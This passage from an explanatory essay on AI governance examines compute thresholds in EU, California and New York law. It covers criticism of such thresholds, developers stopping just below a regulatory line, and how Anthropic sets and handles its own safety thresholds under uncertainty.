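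| California's SB 53 (2025) | More than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning | The developer must publish a transparency report when it releases the model, and report critical safety incidents. If its yearly revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. |
| New York's RAISE Act (signed 2025) | More than 10²⁶ operations | From 1 January 2027, large developers must publish safety plans and report safety incidents within 72 hours. |

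None of these laws bans a model for crossing its line. European law presumes that a model above 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, but the provider can argue that it does not. The Commission can also designate a model below the line on other grounds, such as its abilities or its number of users. California's law requires large developers that cross its line to set capability thresholds of their own and state them in their plans.

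New York's legislature originally passed a version that also counted a developer's spending on computing. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

The American lines, at 10²⁶ FLOP, are ten times as high as the European line of 10²⁵, which suggests that neither follows from how AI works. Both are round numbers because people count in tens. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025, when only a few, such as xAI's Grok 3, appeared to exceed 10²⁶. Both totals have grown since. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning projected that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10²⁶. The counts and projections rely on estimates because many developers don't publish their training compute.

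### Hooker's criticism and the reply

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that compute thresholds are shortsighted and likely to fail, mainly because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Better data, new designs and extra computing when the model is used can all make a model more capable without adding much to the compute used to train it.

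One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a large model from 2023 that the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed in 2024. The smaller model used about a fifth as much training compute, by the formula above. A law with a compute threshold between the two would have covered only the weaker model.

A fixed line therefore marks a higher level of ability as algorithms become more efficient. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take only 10²⁵ in about two years. The European line would then mark the level of ability that the American lines mark now. More and more models would cross each line, and the models below it would also become more capable.

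Hooker recommended setting lines that move as the field changes and combining compute with other measures of risk. But a law with a moving line that covered, for example, the top 5% of each year's models by compute would cover the same share whether all of them were dangerous or none were.

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that compute is the best first filter available because it correlates with capability, developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can in principle check it. A compute threshold also spares small companies, because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler thought that crossing the threshold should prompt tests of the model, and that those tests, rather than compute alone, should determine which safeguards it needs.

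The two papers therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Hooker's examples are a strong objection to treating a model below the line as safe, but a weaker one to examining models above it, as long as regulators can also examine smaller models when they have a reason to. The European law allows this, while California's definition of a frontier model depends on compute alone.

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that used a compute threshold, warning that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones, or more so. A year later he signed SB 53, which also uses a compute threshold but mainly requires disclosure, so a crude threshold does less harm.

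### Staying just below the line

Any line gives people a reason to stop just short of it. French labour law imposes many extra duties on firms with 50 or more employees, and the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found an unusually large number of firms just below that size.

An AI developer could do the same with little loss of capability. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise about 15 points with each tenfold increase in compute, so a developer that planned to use 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP could get below the European line of 10²⁵ by giving up about 0.6 points. The developer of a model at 3.8 × 10²⁵ would have to give up almost nine points, which few would do to avoid paperwork. Gaming is therefore mainly a problem close to the line. Regulators could look for it by checking whether suspiciously many models stop just below the line.

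Developers can also move compute outside the training total that a law counts. They can use a large model to write training text for a small one, or let a model reason for longer when people use it. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines address the first method by counting the compute used to generate training data, but extra reasoning after release adds nothing to the training total.

### When a chosen line is worth having

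The best argument for a stipulated line is that it can stop a company from reasoning as in the sorites paradox, clearing one model after another because each is only slightly more capable than the last. A Friday deadline similarly stops people from putting off an unwelcome task, even if Friday is no better than Thursday or Saturday.

A threshold, like a deadline, works only if people don't reopen it just because they are about to reach it. If a company sets its threshold at a speed-up of two and reaches 1.97, the fact that nothing special happens at two isn't a good reason to move the threshold, because that was equally true when the company chose the number. New evidence that the risk is lower than people thought would be a better reason.

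A threshold can also be set low to leave a margin before an unknown critical value. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year, as Epoch AI has estimated, a threshold ten times lower gives about a year and a half more notice. It also covers more models that are harmless. That is reasonable if developers only have to run some tests and publish the results, but a serious drawback if they have to stop development.

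Nobody can calculate the right safety margin without knowing roughly where the danger begins. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer between its tests and its thresholds. The company removed that figure in October 2024 because the science of testing was not mature enough for it to determine how large a buffer it needed. It was honest to drop a falsely precise number, but an uncertain buffer is usually better than none. Engineers routinely build bridges stronger than their calculations require because the calculations might be wrong.

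Setting a line is reasonable when danger tends to rise with the quantity it limits, someone other than the company can measure that quantity in time, and a false alarm does much less harm than a missed danger. Compute lines do well on measurement but are only loosely connected to danger, and the connection weakens as algorithms improve. Anthropic's factor of two is much more closely connected to danger, but the estimates are too uncertain to settle close cases, and outsiders can't see most of the evidence.

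Anthropic could improve its threshold, even without a better number, by saying in advance what happens when the measurement is unclear. Its October 2024 policy required it to make an affirmative case that its models were sufficiently far from a threshold. The present policy treats this threshold as met if Anthropic determines that it has been, so uncertainty now counts in favour of carrying on.

When a threshold is meant as an early warning, uncertainty should favor treating it as crossed. If Anthropic had to treat the threshold as crossed unless it could show that the speed-up was clearly below two, its private estimate in August would have been enough to trigger the safeguards, and nobody would have needed to decide whether the speed-up was 1.97 or 2.
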